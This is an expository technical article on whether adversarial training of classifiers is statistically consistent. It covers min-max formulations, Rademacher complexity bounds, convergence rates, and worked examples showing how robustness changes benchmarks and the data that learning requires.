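# Is adversarial training statistically consistent? Convergence rates and the statistical cost of robustness

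## Adversarial training as minimising average worst-case loss

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not spoil the prediction. It replaces each training example with the worst version within a small distance and fits the model to those versions. The method developed in image classification in the 2010s, but it raises an older statistical question: as the training sample grows, does the fitted model approach the one that unlimited data would select, and how much more data does it need than an ordinary fit?

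Adversarial training was developed in response to the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described these as inputs with a small but worst-case change that leads a model to a wrong answer, often a confident one. In their simplest case, a linear model (logistic regression) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most damaging direction, it misclassified 99%.

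A linear model scores an input x by a weighted sum w·x. If an attacker may change each of the d coordinates by at most ε, the most effective way to lower the score is to shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁. With hundreds of coordinates, the drop is large even though no single coordinate changes much.

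Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss at perturbed inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) dropped the ordinary term and wrote the task as a single optimisation problem. They trace this kind of problem back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. Statistical theory mostly uses their formulation.

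### The min-max problem

The training data are n independent examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) drawn from an unknown distribution, where each input x is a list of d numbers and y is its label. A model f comes from a fixed class F, such as all linear functions with bounded weights or all networks of one architecture. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction is.

The perturbation set of x contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for it, usually all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The norm is part of the definition. Under the maximum norm every pixel may move by up to ε at once, whereas under the Euclidean norm the pixels share one budget. The robust loss of f on an example is its largest loss over that set:

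ℓ̃(f; x, y) = max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The adversarial risk R(f, ε) is the expected robust loss over the whole distribution, and the empirical adversarial risk Rₙ(f, ε) is its average over the n training examples. At ε = 0 the perturbation set shrinks to the point x, and R(f, 0) is the clean risk, the expected loss on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial training then means solving

min over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

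The inner maximisation is the attack, and it runs separately for every example. The outer minimisation fits the model.

For logistic regression with labels ±1 and a maximum-norm attack, the inner problem has an exact answer. The attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin y(w·x + b), the signed score that is positive when the prediction is right, so the robust loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

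This resembles adding an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. But here the penalty sits inside the logarithm, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike an ordinary penalty, it can fade once the model predicts with enough confidence.

There is no such formula for neural networks. Even checking whether a given model is robust at a given input is NP-hard, as Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) note in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, so nobody expects an efficient method that works in every case. Practitioners approximate the worst-case loss instead. Mądry and colleagues start at a random point of the perturbation set and repeatedly step in a direction that raises the loss, moving the point back into the set whenever it leaves. For small colour photographs, they took seven such steps per image during training. They then update the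 model using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is computed exactly. Neither condition holds for their networks, and they relied instead on seeing the training loss fall steadily.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives encouraging evidence on the inner maximisation. When the attack was restarted from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. The paper also acknowledges that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. An attack that stops short of the maximum understates the robust loss, so reported figures may be too low. Errors in the outer minimisation affect the guarantee instead. If training stops at an empirical adversarial risk 0.02 above the minimum, that 0.02 enters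 the error guarantee, and more data need not reduce it. Most theorems set both problems aside by assuming an exact minimiser.

### Training risk and true risk

With ε = 0, the min-max problem is empirical risk minimisation, the standard statistical learning method of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the sample. Two quantities describe how well this method has worked. The generalisation gap is the fitted model's true risk minus its empirical risk, and the excess risk is its true risk minus a benchmark. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use the lowest risk of any possible function as the benchmark. They split the excess risk into an estimation error, due to the finite sample, and an approximation error, due to the limits of the class F. For adversarial training, the more useful default benchmark is the lowest adversarial risk within F, which leaves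 only the estimation error.

The gap between training error and true error can be large even when the excess risk is zero. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and the model memorises the training labels. Its training error is 0 and its true error is one half, so the gap is one half. The excess risk is zero because no model could have a true error below one half.

To see how fast either quantity should shrink, we start with a fixed model, one chosen without looking at the data. Its losses on the n examples are independent, each with standard deviation s. Variances of independent numbers add, so the sum of the losses has variance ns² and standard deviation s√n. Dividing by n gives the average loss a standard deviation of s/√n, which shrinks as n grows because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

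For a classifier that errs on 10% of inputs, s is 0.3. With 900 test examples, the measured error rate typically differs from the true rate by about one percentage point, and with 3,600 by about half a point. Quadrupling the data halves this difference, so one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times the data. The same holds for robust losses, because the attacker perturbs each example separately and the robust losses of a fixed model are therefore still n independent numbers.

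The trouble is that a fitted model is not fixed in advance. It won a search over F on this very sample, and part of its low training loss may be luck. For a finite class the damage is modest. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 misses its expectation by more than t, and the bound is 2exp(−2nt²). Adding up that chance over N models, an argument that Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues (2018) go through in *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, shows that with probability 1 − δ every model in the class has

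|true risk − empirical risk| ≤ √(log(2N/δ) / (2n))

At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.014 for one model and 0.023 for a thousand. The formula is useless for an infinite class, and for some infinite classes no useful bound is possible. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of all functions from the unit interval to itself. For any sample, however large, one of these functions equals 1 at the sample points and 0 everywhere else, so its sample average is 1 and its expectation is 0. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives a loss that is 0 on the training data but averages 1 on new data.

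### Rademacher complexity

To handle infinite classes one needs a measure of how freely a class can chase noise. Rademacher complexity is the usual one. Let H be a class of functions of an example z = (x, y); in the application H contains the losses of all models in F. Attach to each example an independent random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half. Then

Rad(H) = expected value of max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ)

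where the expectation runs over both signs and samples. (For infinite classes "max" means supremum, the least upper bound.) If the expectation runs over the signs alone, with the sample held fixed, the result is the empirical Rademacher complexity. A class that can line up with any pattern of signs scores high.

We can work it out by hand with two examples. One class contains only two loss functions, "always 0" and "always 1", and another contains all four ways of assigning losses 0 and 1 to the two examples. For each pair of signs, the table gives the best average that each class can reach.

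| Signs | "Always 0" and "always 1" | All four assignments |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 1 | 1 |
| + − | 0 | 1/2 |
| − + | 0 | 1/2 |
| − − | 0 | 0 |
| Average (the complexity) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The gap between the two classes widens as n grows. For the pair of constant functions, the complexity is 3/16 at n = 4 and about 0.098 at n = 16, close to 0.4/√n. The class of all assignments can memorise the signs, putting a loss of 1 wherever the sign is positive, so its complexity is the expected share of positive signs, which is one half at every sample size.

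The complexity enters a standard guarantee, which Abernethy and Chang (2015) prove in their lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma*. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in F satisfies

R(f, 0) ≤ Rₙ(f, 0) + 2 Rad(H) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

The inequality holds for all models at once, including the one that the search picked. The last term accounts for an unlucky sample and always shrinks like 1/√n, so whether the whole margin shrinks to zero depends on the complexity. For a finite class of N functions, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by √(2 log N / n). This gives a looser result than the direct count above. For a thousand models at n = 10,000, the margin is 0.087 instead of 0.023. But the complexity can also bound the margin for infinite classes, where counting models gives no bound.

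The complexity also gives a lower bound. Bartlett and colleagues show that the expected largest deviation between risk and empirical risk over the class is at least half the complexity minus √(log 2 / (2n)), and at most twice the complexity. (They take the absolute value of the signed average, which turns the 1/4 in the table into 1/2.) If the complexity does not go to zero, uniform convergence fails, meaning that the empirical risks of the models in the class do not all approach their true risks together.

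The step to adversarial training is short. A robust loss is still a function of one example, and if ordinary losses lie between 0 and 1, so do their maxima. The guarantee therefore carries over with H replaced by the class H̃ of robust losses:

R(f, ε) ≤ Rₙ(f, ε) + 2 Rad(H̃) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) derives a version with the empirical complexity, as Awasthi and colleagues do for margin losses. Rad(H̃) is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Some authors instead use this name for the complexity of worst-case margins, where the worst-case margin is the smallest value of y·f(x′) over the perturbation set. If the loss falls as the margin grows and its slope is at most L in magnitude, the complexity of robust losses is at most L times that of worst-case margins.

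Rad(H̃) can be larger or smaller than Rad(H), depending on the class. For an example where it is smaller, let F contain every classifier with labels ±1, and let ε be so large that each perturbation set covers the whole input space. Any classifier that uses both labels then errs somewhere in every perturbation set, so its robust loss is 1 on every example. This leaves only three robust loss functions, one shared by all these classifiers and one for each constant classifier. Rad(H̃) therefore falls like 1/√n, while Rad(H) stays at one half. The generalisation gap closes, but only because no model in the class can do better than a constant guess.

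### Exponent, constant and limit

Suppose that the distance between the fitted model and its target, in risk or in some other measure, behaves for large n like

a + C·n^(−k)

Robustness could lower the exponent k, raise the constant C, or leave a remainder a that no amount of data removes.

A lower exponent k means more data is needed, and the gap widens as the target error shrinks. Halving the error takes four times the data at k = 1/2 and sixteen times at k = 1/4. Without an attack, the exponent can exceed 1/2. Bounds that hold uniformly over a class cannot in general beat 1/√n, but Bartlett and colleagues describe cases in which the excess risk falls almost as fast as 1/n, for instance when a suitably simple class contains a perfect predictor. An attack can rule out a perfect predictor, because if two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, their perturbation sets overlap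 and no classifier can label a shared point correctly for both.

A larger constant C multiplies the data required by the same factor at every target accuracy. At k = 1/2, doubling C requires four times the data, and increasing it by a factor of √d requires d times the data. Awasthi and colleagues find such a factor for linear models with Euclidean-bounded weights under a maximum-norm attack, where the adversarial complexity of margins includes a term of order ε√(d/n). The rate in n is unchanged, but the factor of √d can still greatly increase the data required if d is in the thousands.

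Adversarial training can converge to a different limit from standard training because it minimises a different function. Take logistic regression with a single input x and no intercept, and let the average of yx be 0.1. With unlimited data and no attack, the best weight is positive, since x carries some information about y. Now let ε be 0.2. At w = 0 the adversarial risk rises in both directions, with slope (0.2 − 0.1)/2 towards positive weights and (0.2 + 0.1)/2 towards negative ones. Because the risk is convex in w, zero is its only minimum. Adversarial training therefore discards the input, and is more likely to do so as the sample grows. A zero weight gives the lowest adversarial risk, but its clean risk stays above the minimum however much data is available.

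## What it means for adversarial training to be consistent

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right answer as data accumulate, but for adversarial training, several values could count as the right answer. In the one-input logistic regression just described, the weight with the lowest adversarial risk is zero, while the best weight on unperturbed inputs is positive. Adversarial training converges to zero, so it is consistent for the first weight and inconsistent for the second.

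The table distinguishes six of them. Here fₙ is the model fitted to n examples, θₙ is its parameter vector, and f* is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error for the distribution.

| Claim | Target | Benchmark | What must tend to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the class | Lowest adversarial risk within F | min of R(f, ε) over F | R(fₙ, ε) → benchmark as n grows |
| Best of all classifiers | Lowest adversarial risk of any classifier | min of R(f, ε) over all f | R(fₙ, ε) → benchmark as n grows |
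| Surrogate loss | Lowest adversarial classification error | min of that error over all f, or over F | Error → benchmark whenever the adversarial surrogate risk → its own minimum |
| Robust parameters | Parameters with the lowest adversarial risk | θ(ε), the robust optimum | θₙ → θ(ε) as n grows, with ε fixed |
| True parameters | Parameters that generated the data | θ* | θₙ → θ* as n grows, generally with ε → 0 |
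| Bayes classifier | Classifier with the lowest clean error | f* | fₙ → f* as n grows, generally with ε → 0 |

### Approaching the lowest risk

Most guarantees for adversarial training bound the difference between the fitted model's risk and that of the best model in the class, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee about the model itself. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) states that methods optimising accuracy or robustness converge to the correct model, in general at rate 1/√n. Its own theorem is narrower and concerns replacing an old model with a new one that may make only a limited share of errors on examples the old model got right. Assuming uniform convergence over the class, the theorem shows that the fitted model's risk approaches that of the best model that meets this constraint. The proof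 does not show that the fitted model itself approaches any particular function.

The lowest adversarial risk over all classifiers is a harder target, because a fixed class may contain no classifier that attains it. If the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.3 and some curved boundary achieves 0.2, a linear learner stays at least 0.1 above the target at every sample size. Reaching the target in general requires a class that grows with the sample or a method that adapts to the data in some other way. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites a result of this kind by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri for nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers combined with a pruning step.

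### A two-point example

A learner that attains the lowest possible adversarial risk may not converge to a single classifier. Suppose class + has probability 0.6 and all its examples are at x = 0, while class − has probability 0.4 and all its examples are at x = 1. The attacker can move an input by up to ε = 0.6, so a positive example can end up anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6, and a negative one anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6.

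The two ranges overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, so no classifier can withstand the attack on both classes. Labelling the shared point 0.5 as + means the negative examples are misclassified under attack, which adds 0.4 to the adversarial error, while labelling it − means the positive examples are misclassified, which adds 0.6. The lowest possible adversarial error is therefore 0.4.

If a rule predicts − at or above a threshold t and + below it, a positive example is safe from the attack when t is above 0.6, and a negative one when t is at most 0.4.

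| Threshold t | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| t ≤ 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 < t ≤ 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 < t ≤ 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 < t ≤ 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| t > 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every threshold above 0.6 attains the minimum adversarial error. A threshold of 0.8 labels all unperturbed inputs correctly, while a threshold of 2 predicts + for every input in the data and gets all the negative examples wrong. Both have the same adversarial error because both misclassify the negative examples under attack.

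More data does not help to choose between thresholds above 0.6, because on any sample they all have the same empirical adversarial error, which is the share of negative examples. Adversarial training selects one of these thresholds whenever positive examples are in the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that they are not is at most exp(−n/50), which is below 0.00005 at n = 500. The excess adversarial risk therefore goes to zero very quickly. But a learner could return t = 0.8 for even sample sizes and t = 2 for odd ones without increasing its adversarial risk. Its threshold would never converge, and its clean error would alternate between 0 and 0.4.

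This can also happen when the data are not concentrated at two points. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example on the line in which both classes have densities. Class − has density 1/5 for |x| up to 1/4, and class + has density 3/5 for |x| between 1/4 and 1, so 10% of examples are negative. For ε = 1/8, predicting + everywhere has the lowest adversarial risk, 0.1. Predicting − on any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 leaves that risk unchanged, because the positive examples are too far away for the attacker to push them into the interval, and the attacker can push every negative example out of it, except possibly one at exactly 0. However, predicting − on the whole interval lowers the clean error from 0.1 to 0.05.

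The Bayes classifier, which predicts − for |x| up to 1/4, has zero clean error in this example. Its adversarial risk is 0.2, twice the minimum, because the attacker can move examples across the boundary from both sides. Minimisers of adversarial risk vary in clean error, so Frank suggests that choosing carefully among them could reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training does not select among these minimisers, so a further criterion, such as the clean loss, would be needed.

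### Which benchmark to subtract

The word "excess" is as incomplete as "consistent". Return to the two points, still with ε = 0.6, but let the class F contain only thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4. Every model in F has an adversarial error of 0.6, so the learner has nothing to lose in its choice. Its excess is 0 over the best model in the class and 0.2 over the best classifier of any kind. Over the Bayes risk, the lowest clean error, it is 0.6. The three figures fit together in one sum:

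R(fₙ, ε) − R(f*, 0) = [R(fₙ, ε) − min over F of R(f, ε)]
 + [min over F of R(f, ε) − min over all f of R(f, ε)]
 + [min over all f of R(f, ε) − R(f*, 0)]

In the example, the decomposition is 0.6 = 0 + 0.2 + 0.4. The first bracket is the estimation error, which can shrink with n. The second is the approximation error, which shrinks only if the class becomes richer. The third is the error caused by the attack. It does not depend on the learner, so it would remain even if the learner knew the distribution exactly.

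Zhang and colleagues measure excess from the Bayes risk so that it includes the increase in risk caused by the attack. They add the first two brackets together, as the excess over the best adversarial risk, and study the third separately. For the smooth distributions they consider, the worst-case increase from the attack depends on the radius and not on the sample size, so their excess risk need not vanish at a fixed radius, even for a perfect learner. A learner can still be consistent in adversarial risk, because that criterion excludes the third bracket.

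An attack with a positive radius can also leave the lowest achievable risk unchanged. In the two-point example, this happens for every ε below 0.5, because the two ranges don't meet and a threshold of 0.5 classifies everything correctly under attack. At ε = 0.5, the lowest achievable risk jumps from 0 to 0.4. Whether the excess over the Bayes risk tends to zero in this example therefore depends on how far apart the classes are, and a larger sample makes no difference.

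Published results use different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues note that Dohmatob's work on linear classifiers compares with the best robust linear risk, while Dan and colleagues compare with the lowest adversarial risk under a Gaussian mixture model. Two theorems about "adversarial excess risk" can thus disagree on whether it vanishes for the same learner on the same data, and both be right. An adversarial benchmark is more useful for finding out how much data robust learning needs, since it isolates the effect of the sample. The Bayes benchmark suits someone deciding whether robustness is worth the trade-off.

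### When training minimises a surrogate

The errors in the example are counts of wrong predictions, which are hard to minimise directly, so in practice training minimises a surrogate such as the logistic loss. More data may bring the adversarial logistic risk down to its minimum, but a proof of consistency must also show that the adversarial classification error falls to its own minimum.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) calls a loss adversarially consistent for a distribution if every sequence of functions that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk in the limit also minimizes the adversarial classification error in the limit. If this holds for every distribution, the loss is called adversarially consistent without qualification. The definition involves only the loss and the distribution, not a sample, so it leaves open whether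 any training procedure produces a sequence that minimizes the surrogate risk.

For the two points, the logistic loss passes. Let v be the score that a function gives to the shared point 0.5, where a positive score means a prediction of +. The attacker can move either class there, so the adversarial logistic risk is at least

0.6 log(1 + exp(−v)) + 0.4 log(1 + exp(v))

This expression is lowest at v = log 1.5, about 0.41, where it equals about 0.67. A constant function with that score attains the bound. Any function that comes close to the minimum must have scores near or above 0.41 over the whole range of the positive examples. It therefore classifies them correctly even under attack and reaches the lowest adversarial error, 0.4.

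Here too, the adversarial logistic risk does not determine the clean error. A function can keep the score 0.41 up to x = 0.6 and then drop to −5 at x = 1 with the same adversarial logistic risk as the constant function, because the attacker moves the negative examples back to where the score is higher. This function labels all clean inputs correctly, whereas the constant function gets 40% of them wrong.

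Frank reports, citing Meunier and colleagues, that no convex loss, including the logistic loss, is consistent for every distribution in adversarial training. Consistency also depends on the class of functions considered. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, distinguish consistency over all measurable functions, in effect all classifiers, from consistency within a class, where both minima are taken over that class only. A result for all functions does not automatically apply to linear models or networks of a fixed size, because a minimising sequence within the class may stay far from the overall minimum.

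### Convergence of parameters and classifiers

Parameters can converge only if the minimiser is unique or the learner has a rule for choosing among several. The threshold in the two-point example meets neither condition. Where the robust optimum is unique, it is the natural limit of adversarial training at a fixed radius. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) proves that an adversarially robust estimator for linear regression is consistent.

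An analyst who wants to know how strongly each input affects the outcome needs to estimate the parameters that generated the data. A fixed perturbation radius generally biases these estimates, so theorems about them let the radius shrink as the sample size n grows. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) sets the radius to η/n^γ, with η and γ positive constants, in models that include linear and logistic regression. The estimate then converges to the true parameters, with an error of order 1/√n if γ is at least 1/2 and of order 1/n^γ otherwise. The theorem is of little use against an attacker of constant strength, because the radius used in training soon falls below the attacker's.

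Sometimes the analyst only needs to know which parameters are zero. An estimator is selection consistent if the probability of identifying them correctly tends to one. Xie and Huo find that, with a radius of order 1/√n under a maximum-norm attack, ordinary adversarial training sets a truly zero parameter to exactly zero with a probability that stays positive in the limit. This is weaker than selection consistency, which they obtain from a two-step version that weights the perturbations. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (2026) links the same order of radius to "model selection consistency" for inverse covariance matrices, but its asymptotic corollary also establishes only a positive probability of a zero estimate.

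Convergence to the Bayes classifier is a demanding target because the optimal boundary usually moves with ε. Take two classes on the line, normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, where the class at −1 makes up 60% of the data. The Bayes classifier switches its prediction at x = 0.20. Under attack, the comparison is no longer between the two densities at the boundary itself. As Frank shows, for a boundary point a with class − on its left, the density of class − at a − ε must equal that of class + at a + ε, each weighted by its class's share. Solving this for the normal example gives

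a = log(0.6/0.4) / (2(1 − ε)), for ε below 1

At ε = 0.5, the boundary is at 0.41, and adversarial training over thresholds approaches that point rather than 0.20 as the sample grows. To reach 0.20, the radius ε also has to shrink. Morris and Murray (2024) prove in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that, with unlimited data and under suitable conditions, optimal robust classifiers approach the Bayes classifier as the radius shrinks. With finite samples, the sample size has to grow while the radius shrinks.

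*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proves that a gradient estimate is "asymptotically consistent" as the number of random perturbations drawn for a single image grows. The model and the image stay fixed, and the size of the training set plays no role. The estimate converges to the gradient of the average loss over random perturbations of that image, rather than the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem does not cover the paper's practical algorithm, which, for efficiency, draws one perturbation per image and changes the weights.

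## The argument for a 1/√n rate and what it assumes

If the target is the lowest adversarial risk in the class F, three inequalities prove that adversarial training is consistent. Let g be a model in F that attains this minimum, and let fₙ be the model that minimises the empirical adversarial risk. (If no model attains the minimum, g can be one that comes as close to it as desired.) Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true and empirical adversarial risks differ by at most B(n) for every model in F. Then

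R(fₙ, ε) ≤ Rₙ(fₙ, ε) + B(n)

Rₙ(fₙ, ε) ≤ Rₙ(g, ε)

Rₙ(g, ε) ≤ R(g, ε) + B(n)

The top line applies the assumption to the fitted model, and the bottom line applies it to g. The middle line holds because no model in F has a lower empirical adversarial risk than fₙ. Together they give

R(fₙ, ε) − R(g, ε) ≤ 2B(n)

If B(n) shrinks like 1/√n, so does this bound on the excess adversarial risk. The proof uses no property of the perturbations. The same argument, with ordinary losses in place of robust ones, bounds the excess clean risk of standard training.

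For adversarial training, the result covers only adversarial risk. Every input belongs to its own perturbation set, so the clean risk of fₙ is at most its adversarial risk, which is at most R(g, ε) + 2B(n). This bound may be far above the lowest clean risk. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) derives an upper bound on the excess clean risk of adversarially trained estimators. That upper bound grows with the level of robustness and need not converge to zero. An upper bound alone cannot show that the clean risk stays high, and according to the paper, a complete analysis would also need lower bounds.

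### What each assumption contributes

For losses between 0 and 1, a valid choice of B(n) is 2 Rad(H̃) + √(log(2/δ) / (2n)), where Rad(H̃) is the Rademacher complexity of the class H̃ of robust losses. The table shows how the excess risk bound changes when one of the assumptions fails.

| Assumption | Failure | Effect on the bound 2B(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examples | Each example appears m times | B(n/m) replaces B(n), a factor of √m at the usual rate |
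| Same distribution in training and use | The two adversarial risks of a model differ by up to Δ | Adds 2Δ |
| Loss between 0 and 1 | Loss between 0 and M | Multiplies it by M |
| Exact inner maximum | The attack falls short by τ on average at fₙ | Adds τ |
| Global minimiser | Training stops ω above the minimum | Adds ω |
| Rad(H̃) of order 1/√n | Rad(H̃) of order n^(−k), with k below 1/2 | The bound shrinks only like n^(−k) |

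More data does not reduce Δ, τ or ω, so each of them can leave a permanent remainder in the guarantee.

The term τ enters through the middle line of the proof. An imperfect attack never overstates the robust loss, so the risk that training measures for g is at most Rₙ(g, ε). The measured risk of fₙ is no higher than that of g, and the empirical adversarial risk of fₙ is at most τ above its measured risk. Only the attack's shortfall at the fitted model matters, but training tends to make that shortfall large, because minimizing the measured risk favors models on which the attack fails. When the loss counts errors, τ is the share of training examples for which an adversarial example exists but the attack misses it.

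The logistic loss, unlike an error count, is not automatically bounded. Suppose every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, the absolute weights sum to at most W, and there is no intercept. The margin is then at least −W, and a maximum-norm attack lowers it by at most εW, so the robust loss is at most log(1 + exp((1 + ε)W)). For W = 10 and ε = 0.1, the attack raises the largest possible loss from about 10 to about 11. Without limits on the weights and inputs, the loss can have infinite variance, and its average may converge more slowly than 1/√n even for one fixed model. For example, if the chance of a loss above t falls like t^(−1.5), the error of the average falls only like n^(−1/3).

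The complexity assumption is the hardest to check. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) notes that Rademacher complexity is of order 1/√n in many common settings. That remark applies to ordinary losses, because the paper's attacker corrupts some of the sources of training data but does not change test inputs. For robust losses, the order has to be proved separately for each hypothesis class.

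### One million classifiers

For a finite class, counting the models gives B(n) without any complexity calculation. Take one million classifiers, 95% confidence and n = 50,000, the size of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the class give

B(n) = √(log(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 50,000)) = √(17.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.013

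The excess risk is therefore at most about 0.026. Because g does not depend on the sample, the last line of the proof needs Hoeffding's inequality for only one model, and a more careful count lowers the bound to 0.019.

The figure is the same for clean and robust losses because the calculation uses only the number of classifiers, the number of examples and the range of the loss. The benchmarks, which are the lowest clean and adversarial errors in the class, can still differ widely. If they are 5% and 40%, standard training comes within 2.6 percentage points of 5% and adversarial training within 2.6 points of 40%. For a finite class, this bound therefore shows no statistical cost of robustness beyond the higher benchmark.

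Increasing the class from a million classifiers to a billion raises B(n) only from 0.013 to 0.016, because class size enters through a logarithm. Neural networks with weights stored on a computer also form a finite class, but a very large one. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, which makes B(n) about 15 at n = 50,000. That bound is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples.

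### Faster and slower cases

The two-point example from the previous section shows that 1/√n is sometimes the best possible rate. With positive examples at 0, negative examples at 1 and ε = 0.6, the learner can protect only one class from the attack, and it should choose the more common one.

Now let the positive share be 50.5% and n be 10,000. The share of positive examples in the sample has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so there is about a 16% chance that most of the sample is negative. When that happens, adversarial training protects the wrong class and has an adversarial error of 0.505 instead of 0.495. More generally, if the positive share is 1/2 + 1/(2√n), the expected excess adversarial risk is about 0.16/√n. A better learner could not improve on this order, because a sample of n labels cannot reliably distinguish this share from 1/2 − 1/(2√n).

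Without the attack, any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies every input correctly, and standard training finds one as soon as its sample contains both classes. Its expected clean error is therefore at most about 0.37/n, whatever the class proportions. The attack slows the rate over this set of distributions from 1/n to 1/√n.

This comparison takes the hardest class share at each sample size. At the fixed 60% share used earlier, the excess adversarial risk falls exponentially.

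Faster rates are also available under attack when some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, which learning theorists call the realizable case. A classifier with an adversarial risk above t survives n examples without an error with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below exp(−nt). Adding this up over N classifiers shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier without a training error has an adversarial risk of at most

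log(N/δ) / n

For the million classifiers above, this is 0.00034, nearly eighty times smaller than 0.026.

A rate faster than 1/√n does not require a perfect classifier if the noise is mild. Training compares two models f and g by the average difference between their losses on the sample. Suppose f has excess risk r over g, and the difference between their losses on a single example has variance v. A sample of size n can make f look better than g only if r is at most a few multiples of √(v/n). If v is bounded by a constant, r can be of order 1/√n. If instead v ≤ C·r, with C the same for all models, then r² is at most a multiple of C·r/n, so r is at most of order C/n. Weaker bounds on v in terms of r give rates of n^(−a), with a between 1/2 and 1.

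In ordinary classification, a margin or low-noise condition provides such a link. Suppose the probability of a positive label, given the input, always differs from one half by at least c, and the class contains the Bayes classifier. If a model disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a share q of inputs, its excess clean risk is at least 2cq and the variance of the loss difference is at most q. This gives C = 1/(2c).

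The condition does not automatically carry over to adversarial training, where the variance link has to hold for the robust losses. In the two-point example, the input determines the label, so there is no label noise, but the adversarial rate is still 1/√n. When the classes are nearly equally likely, protecting either one gives almost the same adversarial risk, but the robust losses of the two choices differ on every example.

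### Updating a model without losing robustness

Angioni and colleagues extend the uniform-convergence argument to model updates. A new classifier can be more robust on average than its predecessor and still misclassify attacked inputs that the old one classified correctly under attack. They call these failures robustness negative flips. Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, is meant to reduce these flips, and they claim that it is consistent at the usual 1/√n rate.

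Their theorem concerns a constrained problem. Let R₀(f, ε) be the adversarial risk of f over the inputs that the old model classifies correctly throughout their perturbation sets. The sample contains n₀ such examples, and R₀,ₙ(f, ε) is the average robust loss over them. With unlimited data, the target is the model g that solves

min over f in F of R(f, ε), subject to R₀(f, ε) ≤ κ

where κ is the tolerated error on inputs that the old model handled. The fitted model f̂ solves the same problem on the sample, with R₀,ₙ in the constraint and a tolerance κₙ.

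Setting κₙ equal to κ can break the proof. If g sits exactly at a positive tolerance, chance pushes its sample error above κ about half the time, and the constraint then excludes it. The fitted model no longer has to match g on the sample, and the middle line of the proof fails. Angioni and colleagues therefore relax the tolerance to

κₙ = κ + B(n₀)

Uniform convergence over the n₀ examples guarantees that g satisfies this looser constraint. The three inequalities then apply as before, and one more application of uniform convergence bounds the error of f̂ on the inputs that the old model handled:

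R(f̂, ε) ≤ R(g, ε) + 2B(n)

R₀(f̂, ε) ≤ κ + 2B(n₀)

The constraint thus has its own rate, 1/√n₀, and an old model that is robust on few examples leaves few to enforce it. In the class of a million classifiers, with n = 50,000 and an old model that is robust on 60% of the examples, n₀ is 30,000 and B(n₀) is about 0.017. A tolerance of 1% is relaxed to 2.7% on the sample, which guarantees at most 4.4% on new data. If the old model is robust on only 10%, that bound rises to 9.4%.

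If the loss counts errors, κ is zero, and some model in the class meets the constraint, the constraint doesn't need to be relaxed. That model makes no errors on the n₀ examples, so it satisfies the strict constraint on every sample. If the class is also finite, the realizable argument gives the faster rate of 1/n₀ for the constraint.

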